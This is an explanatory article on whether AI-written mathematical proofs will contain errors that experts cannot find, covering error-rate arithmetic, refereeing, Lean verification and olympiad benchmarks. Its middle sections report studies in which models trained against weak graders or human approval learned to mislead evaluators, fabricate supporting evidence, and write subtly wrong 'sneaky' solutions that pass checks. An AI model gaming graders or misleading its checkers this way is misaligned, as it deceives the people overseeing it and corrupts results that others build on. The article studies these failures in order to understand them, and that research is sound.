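# Forecasting whether AI-written proofs will contain errors that experts cannot find

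## What the forecast says

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement must be true, given assumptions its readers already accept. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write many proofs of new research-level theorems. On 6 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model. A day later it withdrew three of them because a sign error broke a central argument, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

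OpenAI caught that error within a day, but the forecast concerns errors that nobody catches. Under this forecast, models will improve but their proofs will still contain some errors. Checking those proofs will become too much work for mathematicians in other fields, and specialists will also miss the errors that remain. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, written after an early test of AI systems on research problems, summarizes the concern: "subtly wrong proofs may soon overwhelm human resources."

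*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem more exactly. In what it calls a "post-comprehension regime", at least one of four conditions holds and the usual ways of measuring AI progress stop working. Two of the conditions apply directly to proofs: people cannot practically verify an answer that a model presents as correct, and people cannot evaluate answers as a whole. The paper is about testing and ranking AI models rather than the state of mathematics, but the difficulty is the same.

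### Informal proofs, referees and formal proofs

To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, call them 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2(a + b), which is twice a whole number, so it is even. This is an informal proof, one written in ordinary mathematical prose that a reader has to check. Even this proof skips steps, such as why a + b is a whole number, and a trained reader fills them in without noticing. Research proofs skip far more. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) points out that a long argument may span hundreds of papers and several fields, and that only a few experts in the world may be able to follow the details.

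Refereeing is the main organised check on informal proofs. When an author sends a paper to a journal, an editor asks one or more specialists, usually anonymous to the author, to report on whether the proof is right and the result is worth publishing. The editor then accepts the paper, asks for changes or rejects it. Specialists here are mathematicians who work in the theorem's field, and non-specialists are people with mathematical training who work elsewhere. *Accepted proofs* (2023) notes that esoteric fields contain relatively few people, and that a reviewer's outlook affects what they find acceptable. Referees can also fail to reach a verdict. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the tightest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculation. After years of review, the referees at *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify all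 of it, according to the Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

Hales then looked for a way to have a computer check the proof. That requires a formal proof, one written in a language precise enough for a program to check every step. Mathematicians write and check formal proofs in software called a proof assistant. The most relevant one here is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013. A small part of Lean, the kernel, accepts or rejects each formal proof, and a shared library, Mathlib, holds reusable definitions and theorems. AI systems can now translate informal mathematics into Lean, a task known as autoformalisation.

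### Gaps, wrong steps and false theorems

A reader who finds an error in a proof does not yet know whether the theorem is true. Suppose a student tries to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even by calling both numbers 2a and noting that their sum, 4a, is even. The theorem is true, but the proof covers only the case where the two numbers are equal. Now suppose the student concludes from the same sum that two even numbers always add up to a multiple of 4. The student has made the same mistake, but this theorem is false, since 2 + 4 = 6.

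A gap that a specialist could fill is less serious. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) draws on philosophers' work to sort such gaps by what the author did. In an enthymematic gap, the author worked through the details but left some out as unnecessary for the audience. In an untraversed gap, the author never verified every step, and in exceptional cases no mathematician has. Most of these turn out to be harmless. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is a large-scale example. According to *Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts* (2021), mathematicians announced it as complete in 1983, then found a number of gaps and filled them over the following decades.

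A wrong step in the proof of a true theorem does more damage. Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993, but a reviewer found a significant flaw that took Wiles another year to repair, according to Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*. The theorem was true, but nobody had a proof of it until the repair. A false theorem does the most damage, because any later result that relies on it loses its support, and no repair of the original argument can restore that support.

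The clearest rule for telling a gap from a real flaw comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved but not published. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked referees who were unsure how to classify an error or gap whether a mathematician with the right knowledge could fix it reliably enough that nobody would need to review the fix. If the answer was yes, the solution passed with minor revisions, and otherwise it needed major ones. In what follows, a proof is flawed by the same rule if it contains an error or gap whose repair would need checking. A flaw is subtle if a competent reader may miss it.

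### Four claims in one forecast

The forecast bundles together four claims, and any of them could come true without the others.

1. Flaws in AI-written proofs become subtler as models improve.
2. Non-specialists can no longer afford to check the proofs.
3. Specialists miss flaws even when they try to find them.
4. Formal checking does not make up for what human readers lose.

*No LLM Solved Yu Tsumura's 554th Problem* (Frieder and Hart, 2025) provides a useful baseline for the claim about subtlety. In August 2025, it reported the results of giving 16 models a short exercise in group theory. The models had to show that if two elements x and y generate a group and satisfy xy² = y³x and yx² = x³y, then the group contains only the identity. All 16 failed, and Frieder and Hart could identify the lines where each proof broke. OpenAI's o3, for instance, assumed that xyx⁻¹ must be a power of y, but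 the given relation guarantees this only for xy²x⁻¹. The theorem is true, but anyone who knows basic group theory can see the error in the proof once they reach that line.

Errors on harder problems already seemed harder to spot. *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level proof writing, found models "quite economical with their mistakes", adding perhaps one simplifying assumption or one incorrect claim to an otherwise sound argument. In late 2026, *K2-Horizon* (2026) described papers that read well but contain a fundamental problem that takes an expert a long time to find. Neither observation measures a trend, because both the problems and the models differ.

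The claim about non-specialists concerns the time and money needed to check a proof. A number theorist can learn enough stochastic analysis to check a proof in that field, but perhaps not in a week, and the effort may not be worth it for a minor lemma. Dense writing makes checking take even longer. Several mathematicians said that proofs by the AI system described in *ProofCouncil* (2026) were dense, and that someone would need to expand them before non-experts in the subfield could read them.

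The claim that specialists cannot find the errors is much stronger. Longer checking times alone do not establish it, because a specialist who needs three days instead of one still finds the flaw. Evidence for it would be a proof that competent specialists read carefully, accepted, and later had to reject. Such cases are easy to imagine, since Scientific American describes models making a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation, or citing a published result as if it were stronger than it is.

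Most of the practical consequences depend on the claim about formal checking. A program can check every step of a formal proof, but a formal statement or definition may not express what the informal one does (misformalisation). The proof assistant may also have a soundness bug, which lets it accept a false statement. Even a correct check of the formal proof need not cover the paper that comes with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a Cambridge-led team found that the Lean proof behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement does not correspond to the written one. According to *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026), 0.263 per cent of one large formal release was left for people to read, and nobody read it.

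The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that experts can fail to fully understand a proof whose correctness is about as secure as mathematics can make it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released the proof, which he had developed with its model Claude, as about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later two organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof of the classical hypothesis. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Fields medallist James Maynard observed that no human yet fully understands the proof. If every important AI proof arrived in this form, the claims about readers could all be true and theorems would be little less reliable, though the claims would still matter a good deal to anyone who wants to understand the theorems.

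### What it means that experts cannot find an error

An error may be one that experts have not found yet, cannot find with reasonable effort, or cannot find at all. People who argue about the forecast tend to switch between these meanings, but evidence for one is not evidence for another.

Errors that a specialist has not yet found after months of checking may still be found by more readers with better tools. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had checked it privately for several months and so far judged it favourably. Within eight hours of posting, several mathematicians had reported errors to Vakil, with help from various AI models, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Гипотезу Римана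 попытались доказать дважды с публикациями в один день* (2026).

How much effort it is reasonable to spend looking for an error depends on the theorem's importance. A Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, will draw years of expert attention, while a lemma in a minor paper rarely gets more than an afternoon. Marro and colleagues include a limit on effort in their test by giving the verifier a fixed budget. A critic may object that an answer is wrong or that it is obscure, meaning that missing or vague steps make it impossible to verify within the budget. If either objection stands, the model loses the round.

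Flaws that nobody could detect at all are probably rare in AI-written proofs. Marro and colleagues stress that confirming an entire 50-page proof may be infeasible, while checking whether one particular step follows from the one before is often manageable once somebody has pointed to it. Similarly, a counterexample to a lemma is easy to verify, even if it took a long time to find. But locating an alleged flaw doesn't always settle whether it is real. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix objected to a specific part of Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about whole numbers. Mochizuki rejects the objection, and his long replies have convinced neither them nor much of the international community.

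For most AI-written proofs, it seems best to read the forecast as being about how much effort experts would need to find errors. Marro and colleagues note that although a valid objection shows an answer is wrong, an answer that survives scrutiny has not been shown to be correct.

### The arithmetic of accepted proofs

Two rates determine whether better models make the mathematical literature more or less reliable. The error rate, e, is the share of a model's proofs that are flawed. The miss rate, m, is the share of flawed proofs that a given checker accepts. The checker may be a specialist, a non-specialist or an AI checker (a language model that judges whether an informal proof is correct).

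Take N proofs. Of these, eN are flawed, and the checker accepts emN of them. The other (1 − e)N are correct, and for simplicity the checker accepts them all. The flawed share of accepted proofs is therefore

em / (em + 1 − e).

The figures in the table are illustrative and measure no real model or checker.

| Case | Proofs | Flawed | Flawed but accepted | Correct | Flawed share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
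| Weaker model: e = 0.40, m = 0.05 | 1,000 | 400 | 20 | 600 | 3.2% |
| Better model: e = 0.10, m = 0.40 | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 900 | 4.3% |
| Better model at break-even: e = 0.10, m = 0.30 | 1,000 | 100 | 30 | 900 | 3.2% |
| Better model, old miss rate, more proofs: e = 0.10, m = 0.05 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 9,000 | 0.6% |

The better model makes a quarter as many errors, but a slightly larger share of its accepted proofs are flawed. Among accepted proofs, the odds of flawed against correct are m × e/(1 − e), where m is the miss rate and e is the error rate. When e falls from 0.40 to 0.10, e/(1 − e) falls sixfold, from 2/3 to 1/9. A sixfold rise in the miss rate, from 0.05 to 0.30, would cancel that improvement, and in the example the miss rate rises eightfold, to 0.40.

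The number of accepted flaws, N × e × m, grows in proportion to the number of proofs. In the last row of the table, which has ten times as many proofs and the same checker, the share of flawed proofs drops to 0.6%, but the literature contains 50 of them instead of 20. The share matters most to someone who relies on a single theorem. In a field where papers build on one another, the count matters too, because one flaw can invalidate several results. The sign error in OpenAI's release, for example, also invalidated a construction in two derived papers.

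A rising miss rate does not by itself confirm the forecast. Suppose the weaker model's 400 flawed proofs include 360 with blatant flaws, which every reader catches, and 40 with hard ones, of which readers miss half, giving the 20 misses in the first row. Suppose also that a better model gets 300 of the blatant cases right and nothing else changes. Readers still miss the same 20, but out of 100 flawed proofs, so the miss rate rises from 0.05 to 0.20 even though no flaw has become harder to see. The flawed share of accepted proofs falls to 2.2%. That share would rise only if the better model produced hidden flaws where the weaker one produced visible flaws or correct proofs, or if people gave it harder theorems. It seems very likely that people will give better models harder theorems, so comparing rates from different years can mislead if the problems have changed.

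Real values for e and m are scarce. In University of Washington's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, a mathematician informally estimates that model proofs are right perhaps three-quarters of the time, which would put e near 0.25. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a standard AI checker caught 8 of 10 invalid research proofs, so m was 0.20. If both values held, about 6% of accepted proofs would be flawed, but the first is a guess, the second comes from ten proofs, and they describe different material. There is also no good human baseline. *Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks* finds little beyond anecdote on how often published proofs are wrong.

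The formula leaves out correct proofs that a checker rejects, so it can understate the flawed share. In the same experiment, a stricter AI checker rejected all ten invalid proofs but also failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones. If a checker rejects a share r of correct proofs, the last term of the formula, 1 − e, becomes (1 − e)(1 − r), and the flawed share rises unless the miss rate falls enough to compensate. With r at 0.25, the 4.3% in the table becomes 5.6%.

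### Three views

People can agree on this arithmetic and still make very different forecasts, because they disagree about how the error rate and the miss rate will change. Some expect that models will keep producing persuasive errors, that the miss rate will rise faster than the error rate falls, and that there will be more proofs than the people able to read them can handle. Others expect better models to keep errors rare and AI checkers to make the remaining ones findable, much as such checkers helped to find the errors in Masullo's manuscript. A third group expects the human miss rate to matter less and less, because formal checking by computer will keep proofs practical to evaluate and leave people to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant.

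The disagreement depends on factual questions about human reading and formal checking. The first are whether specialists who read carefully still find the flaws in current AI proofs, how much work that reading takes, and who can still do it. The others are how much a formal certificate leaves unchecked and whether anybody checks the rest. It also matters what observation, by what date, would show that one of these views was wrong.

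## The view that flaws will outrun human readers

The view that AI-written proofs will contain flaws experts cannot find has four premises. First, readers judge a proof partly by how competent it looks, and language models write competently even when they are wrong. Second, models make mistakes that mathematicians do not expect. Third, training removes the mistakes that graders catch but not the ones they miss. Fourth, checking a machine's proof is harder than checking a colleague's.

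Most of the evidence about style and unfamiliar mistakes comes from mathematicians who have read AI-written proofs. Some experiments support the claim about training, but they all used material much easier than research proofs. The main support for the claim about checking is a philosophical argument.

### Fluent writing and the loss of surface signs

Good writing used to be some evidence of good mathematics. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Live Science that a terrible mathematician would also write terribly and emphasise the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he said. He thinks models are much better at sounding right than at being right, and that "they will always look convincing" whether they are right or wrong.

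Referees may depend on such signs more than outsiders would expect. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, cite research suggesting that mathematicians often judge a proof by its overall idea and the author's choice of tools, rather than line by line. They add that some eye-tracking studies suggest otherwise. Reading this way works if authors who choose the right tools also get the routine steps right, but a model can choose the right tools, lay out the argument in the usual order and still get a routine step wrong.

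Human authors can be persuasive and wrong too. When Wiles finished his 1993 lectures on Fermat's last theorem, the audience applauded and newspapers reported that he had proved it, before a reviewer found the flaw. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal told Live Science that some famous papers are wrong because of "little linguistic issues", and he suspects problems in other well-known proofs.

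Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, still gives a reason to trust human authors more. In Buzzard's *Discussion* (2025), a chat thread among users of Lean, she argues that there is usually more evidence for a human proof than the paper contains. Somebody can often supply a missing argument, and the theorem is often true even when the written proof has a mistake. Tao adds that failed attempts and comparisons with earlier work shape how people present a proof, and a machine's proof may have nothing comparable behind it. Eric Vergo, another participant, disagrees, arguing that a model working with Lean leaves a record of its attempts, errors and changes of strategy, which readers could inspect. Tao replies that this matches his experience with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose intermediate attempts he found in some ways more interesting than its final results.

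Readers could also adjust by giving no credit for style when they know that a model wrote the proof, but that relies on authors disclosing it. In the same thread, Timothy Chow warned that if disclosing AI help forces an author to spend months working with a proof assistant, most people will not disclose it. Jason Rute recalled a doctoral student who got a key idea for his thesis from a language model and did not want to say so because he feared people would look down on him.

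Any prover that writes well removes the surface signs of error, whether or not it is reliable. This loss matters less as the error rate falls, because polished writing does no harm when the proof is correct. It probably also matters less to specialists, who can judge the content, than to non-specialists, who must rely mostly on the writing.

### Mistakes that no human would make

Flawed AI proofs often look perfect on the surface, Tao says in The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*. He says the errors are subtle, but once a reader spots them they are "really stupid", and "no human would have actually made that mistake." Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the mathematicians behind First Proof, told Scientific American much the same about the solutions from its first round: "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!"

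Stupid mistakes are hard to find because experienced readers spend less effort checking steps that no competent author would get wrong. Overstated citations and slips in tedious calculations both occur in such steps. Suppose a paper proves a bound for smooth surfaces, and a model cites it for all surfaces. A referee who knows the paper may remember that it contains a bound of this kind and read on without checking the hypotheses.

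Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto thinks students and models also differ in their honesty. He told Scientific American that students make errors, but "they're definitely not trying to make errors", whereas "the models are not very honest". Honesty may not be the right word for a language model, but the difference affects the reader. Tanswell and Berg observe that a person who is stuck might say so and explain where the argument breaks down, while models seem always to give an answer.

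Referees can learn new patterns of error, and some look easy to learn. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Riehl wrote in 2025 that every model she had asked made the same subtle mistake in her field about idempotents, operations that have the same effect whether applied once or twice. The models assumed that their theory works the same way in weak infinite-dimensional categories as in ordinary ones, which experts know to be false. If every model makes the same mistake, a referee can look for it. Referees can also learn to spot overstated citations, since a referee who doubts one can compare the cited paper's hypotheses with those in the proof.

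These lessons go out of date. Tanswell and Berg recall that early models could reproduce the standard proof that √2 is irrational, but often failed on √3 or √23. Those models also made mistakes in basic calculations with numbers of more than three digits. Newer models do much better, so a referee who had learned to look for such failures would gain little from it now. Tanswell and Berg also say that the errors can be arbitrary, unpredictable and anywhere in a proof, though Riehl's experience suggests that at least some of them cluster.

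This premise depends on today's models more than the other three do. A better model may stop overstating citations, and its remaining errors might look ordinary to a mathematician. But there could still be a delay with each new model, because referees can only learn its typical errors after it has written many flawed proofs and someone has found the flaws.

### How training selects errors

Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If a problem has a numerical answer, the grader can compare the model's answer with the correct one. For a proof, the grader has to judge the argument, and a grader that is a trained model will sometimes get it wrong. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) states that, for computer programs, optimising against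 a learned grader "drifts toward outputs that score well without being correct".

An invented example shows how this could happen with proofs. Suppose a model writes 100 proofs, of which 50 are correct, 40 have obvious flaws and 10 have subtle ones. The grader accepts all the correct proofs, 2 of the obviously flawed ones and 8 of the subtly flawed ones. Of the 60 accepted proofs, 10 are flawed, so the flawed share has fallen from a half to a sixth. But the remaining flaws are harder to see, because 8 of the 10 are subtle, compared with 10 of the original 50.

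If training repeated this selection many times, the subtle flaws would fade as well, because the grader accepts them less often than it accepts correct proofs. Suppose the grader accepts correct proofs at rate c and proofs with a certain kind of flaw at rate a. Each round then multiplies the odds of that flaw, relative to correct proofs, by a/c. Flaws with a below c die out, those with a equal to c persist, and those with a above c spread. The premise therefore holds only if training produces flawed proofs that the grader accepts at least as often as correct ones, which an imperfect grader alone does not guarantee.

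### Experiments on legibility

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether rewarding a model for correct answers makes its solutions harder to check. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems and rewarded it only for reaching the right final answer. The model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

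The researchers showed contractors solutions that the model wrote before training and at two later stages. The contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. They judged the later solutions less accurately and more slowly, and accuracy and speed declined most on problems that the model could not reliably solve. According to OpenAI's summary, the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions. In the whole study, which also covered solutions from other training methods, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements.

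The grader checked only the answer, so this training did not reward the model for keeping its explanation readable. It also did not reward the model for misleading anyone.

Rewarding a model for human approval can do more damage. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is trained to get high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested models trained this way on questions about long passages of text. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per answer to decide whether it was right. They approved more answers from the trained model, but it was hardly more accurate than before training. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

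After training, the model's wrong answers were more convincing. Wen and colleagues calculated the miss rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which largely ruled out the possibility that it had just stopped making the easy mistakes. Evaluators reported that the trained model picked out or invented supporting evidence and used subtly faulty arguments about cause and effect.

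The same team ran a programming experiment, which comes closer to mathematics. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests. In a pilot study, such evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding the model for passing a problem's two simplest tests. After this training, the miss rate rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained model wrote programs that were partly wrong but passed the evaluators' tests. Its programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

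That is close to what the forecast predicts for proofs, but the grader was deliberately weak. A grader that ran every test for the problem, 34 on average, would have rejected those programs. The best objection to the premise about training is that a stronger grader may remove errors instead of hiding them.

Kirchner and colleagues provide some evidence for the objection with a game between a large model called the prover and a smaller one called the verifier. The verifier scores how likely a solution is to be correct. The prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and with wrong ones in its sneaky role. Each round begins with a new verifier, which learns from the solutions of earlier rounds. Ideally, the helpful prover would always write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and no prover of the same kind could convince it of a wrong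 one.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became much harder to see. One early solution that scored well answered a question about lemonade sales with several paragraphs of musing on lemonade and the seller's state of mind. A later one calculated how much two flatmates should each pay for paint. It added the areas of their rooms to get 1,150 square feet, then divided by the 400 that a gallon covers and gave the result as 3.25 instead of 2.875. So it had them buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75. The rest of the reasoning was sound. Contractors also became less accurate at judging sneaky solutions from later rounds, but this was a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

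But the verifiers improved too, and sneaky provers needed more and more training to fool them. When the verifier was about a hundredth of the prover's size, no sneaky prover succeeded after the initial round within the training the researchers allowed. The helpful prover's solutions became easier for contractors to judge. By the end, they were as easy to check as the original model's and more often correct, but they were correct less often than solutions from the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

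A larger verifier did not always help. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it failed to become more robust from round to round, and the resulting solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they cannot rule out that badly chosen training settings caused the failure. If their suspicion is right, a copy of a model may be a poor grader of that model's proofs, however capable it is.

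*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) splits the work between two models to try to avoid the tax. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites the solution in a form that a small verifier can check. On grade-school problems, the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a single prover trained much as in the 2024 study. The models were small, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

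It is unclear how well this would work for proofs. Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if it ends with the same answer as the original, which happened 99.8% of the time. Two proofs of the same theorem always end with the same statement, so this test could not detect a translator that had changed the argument. Also, when the solver is wrong, the game as Kim and Lee define it requires the translator to argue for the wrong answer, and the verifier is the only safeguard.

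Some of the 2024 result may already be out of date. Kim and Lee suggest that part of the tax could come from making a model reason and explain itself in the same text. Today's reasoning models usually work through a problem before they write the final proof, so the proof doesn't have to include all the clutter from the search.

The experiments make it plausible that training against a weak grader hides errors from people in a hurry. They are much weaker evidence about a specialist who has a month, since the human judges had between 45 seconds and ten minutes and worked on school problems, reading questions and programs. The mechanism applies to any prover, however capable, whose training rewards flaws that the grader cannot tell from correct work.

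### The reverse centaur

Even if AI-written proofs contained no more errors than human ones, readers might find those errors harder to catch. Tanswell and Berg argue this using a distinction from the writer Cory Doctorow. A centaur is a person assisted by a machine, such as a chess grandmaster who prepares with a computer but plays the match alone. A reverse centaur is a person who watches for mistakes while a machine does the main work, such as a driver supervising a car's autopilot. A mathematician who checks a model's proof is a reverse centaur, because the model did the creative work.

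The argument for this view starts from the claim that people are bad at staying vigilant for long. Doctorow's example is code review, which he thinks is harder than writing code, and harder still when the code is usually fine. Tanswell and Berg say the same of proofs, where mathematicians regularly miss mistakes.

They also argue that the usual ways of checking a proof fail when a model wrote it. Mathematicians learn to check proofs by reading ones written by people, who tend to make familiar kinds of mistakes. A referee also assumes that the author is writing in good faith and shares the norms of the field, and so skims the standard phrases and routine set-up that no competent mathematician gets wrong. A model may get these wrong, so the referee has to check every line, even though the fluent style makes it easy to relax.

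Tanswell and Berg add a more philosophical worry, based on Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein: any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. They adapt Kripke's example of "quus", a function that agrees with addition until the total passes some enormous number. A model that had learned quus would look reliable until somebody gave it a large enough sum. In another example, a model treats 2 + 2 as 4 except on the 1,389th line of a proof, where it gives 5. A reader would struggle even to predict what such an error would look like. Human mathematicians also learn from finite examples, but they share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that they rarely diverge in this way. Tanswell and Berg consider the danger real for models because models already respond in strange and arbitrary ways.

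The 1,389th line is fanciful, but the mistake about idempotents looks like a mild version of the same thing. The models applied a concept that works in ordinary categories to a setting where it fails.

Tanswell and Berg therefore conclude that the more reliable models become, the harder their proofs will be to check, because readers cannot stay alert for errors that rarely appear. They expect formal checking to have the same problem, since a model has to translate the proof and a person then has to check the translation.

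They also claim, more broadly, that AI-written proofs cannot provide proper mathematical justification however reliable models become. They compare such proofs to a probabilistic test for prime numbers, whose result can be almost certainly right without being proven. The forecast depends only on the practical claim that readers will miss errors.

The practical claim has weaknesses. Tanswell and Berg acknowledge that "humans are not good at reliably detecting errors in proofs" is an empirical claim too general to test directly. The autopilot comparison is imperfect because a driver may have only a second or two to react, whereas a referee can stop, reread a lemma, work through an example or ask a colleague. AI-written proofs also may not have to meet a very high standard, since the studies of peer review that Tanswell and Berg cite suggest that referees often do not check human papers thoroughly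 for correctness.

A loss of vigilance does not necessarily make accepted proofs less reliable either. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10% to 1%. If a reader used to miss one flawed proof in ten, about 1.1% of the proofs they accepted were flawed. If they now accept everything without checking, that share is 1%. For a more careful reader, who used to miss only one flawed proof in twenty, the share was about 0.55%. At the new error rate, it would rise if they began to miss more than 55% of flawed proofs. The argument is therefore strongest for the most careful readers, who are likely to be specialists.

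Referees would find it hard to stay alert when reading any author, human or machine, who is almost always right, so better models will not remove this difficulty. The claim that referees cannot assume good faith and common sense is more specific to current models, and it would weaken if a model's errors came to resemble those of a good mathematician.

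## The view that better models will keep errors rare and findable

One reason to expect AI-written proofs to become more trustworthy as models improve is that error rates have fallen quickly. Another is that an AI checker can examine the thousandth proof as carefully as the first, while people lose concentration when errors are rare. And if checking a proof is easier than finding one, a model that can write research proofs should also be able to check them. Each generation of models would then make fewer errors and catch more of those that remain.

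The evidence that error rates are falling is strong for competition problems but weaker for research. AI checkers have also improved. The best ones miss few flaws in olympiad proofs, but they still accept about a quarter of the flawed proofs in a set that researchers chose for being hard to judge.

### Olympiad scores

The USA Mathematical Olympiad gives the country's strongest high-school students six problems that require full proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 reasoning models on the 2025 problems. The best model scored 25% and the others scored less than 5%.

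OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 exam paper, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), which describes MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics. GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 47.0%. Even Step 3.5 Flash, which costs about eight cents a problem on average across the platform's tests, scored 44.6%, well above the previous year's best model.

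AI systems also do well in university-level competitions. The organisers of the 2025 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, agreed to grade AI-written solutions alongside the students' work. A system built on DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale scored 86%, which would have put it among the top three human participants.

These scores are not error rates, because an incomplete proof can still earn points. MathArena ran each model four times, so GPT-5.5 wrote 24 proofs worth 168 points, and its score of 98.2% means it lost three points. It lost them on one to three proofs, so between 4% and 13% of its proofs had something wrong with them. Some of those faults may have been too small to make the proof flawed in the sense used here. Six problems are too few to rank models reliably, but the rise from 25% to 98% is probably too large to be due to the particular problems used.

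### From olympiads to research

An olympiad problem has a fairly short solution, its statement is true, and the graders already know how to prove it. None of this is guaranteed for a research problem. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents an internal model's attempts at ten First Proof problems, says that the problems require complete arguments in specialised fields and that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review."

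A mathematician who asks for a proof of a conjecture may not know whether the conjecture is true. MathArena's BrokenArXiv test covers this situation. The researchers take a result from the abstract of a recent paper, alter it to make it false, and ask a model to prove it. The model passes if it identifies the statement as false or reports that it cannot give a proof. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the time, GPT-5.4 37.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5%.

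Any proof of a false statement is flawed, so GPT-5.5 wrote a flawed proof in more than a quarter of these cases. The test misleads the model by implying that a proof exists, and a careful user could instead ask it to prove or refute the statement. The improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 also supports the optimists. But a model with a nearly perfect olympiad score can still be unreliable when it is not known whether the statement is true.

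GPT-5.5 can also fail to prove true statements from other parts of mathematics. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects 245 proof problems from sources such as university exams and textbooks. GPT-5.5 did best of the 11 models tested, but it solved only 64.5% of the 200 undergraduate problems and 48.9% of the 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. These figures probably understate its ability on ordinary coursework, because the benchmark excludes problems that models solved consistently and its AI checker wrongly rejects some correct proofs. Still, many of the problems come from standard courses, and research proofs routinely rely on that material.

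### How an AI checker works

Most AI checkers are general-purpose language models with special instructions. The prompt contains the theorem, the proof and an explanation of what counts as an error. Kong and colleagues, for example, instruct the model to accept a claim only if the proof justifies it, and to judge conservatively when a step is plausible but poorly supported. The model returns a detailed assessment, a list of errors and the number of the first faulty step.

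Some checkers give one verdict on the whole proof, while others label every step as correct or incorrect. Labelling each step may make the model check more closely, but it can also make it too strict. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) compared three prompts and found that a strict step-by-step one made models reject many correct proofs. They suspect that a model checking step by step can miss how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent problem in an earlier one.

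A checker may also receive a rubric, a list of the steps that earn credit and the mistakes that lose it. For the 2026 olympiad, MathArena's researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro draft rubrics from reference solutions. Several drafts were so rigid that they excluded slight variations on valid approaches, and the researchers had to rewrite most of the rubrics. Even then, small wording problems often misled the checkers. A new research theorem has no reference solution, so its checker usually has to work without such a rubric.

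A model checking a proof may accept it on one run and reject it on the next, so designers often run the check several times and combine the verdicts. They may follow the majority, or accept the proof only if every run accepts it.

### How many flaws the checkers miss

A checker can fail by accepting flawed proofs or by rejecting correct ones, and researchers often combine the two in a measure called balanced F1. If a checker accepts a share a of the correct proofs and rejects a share b of the flawed ones, its balanced F1 is

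2ab / (a + b),

usually written as a number out of 100. The miss rate is 1 − b. A checker that accepts everything has a = 1 and b = 0, so it scores 0 even if most of the proofs are correct. Tossing a coin would score 50.

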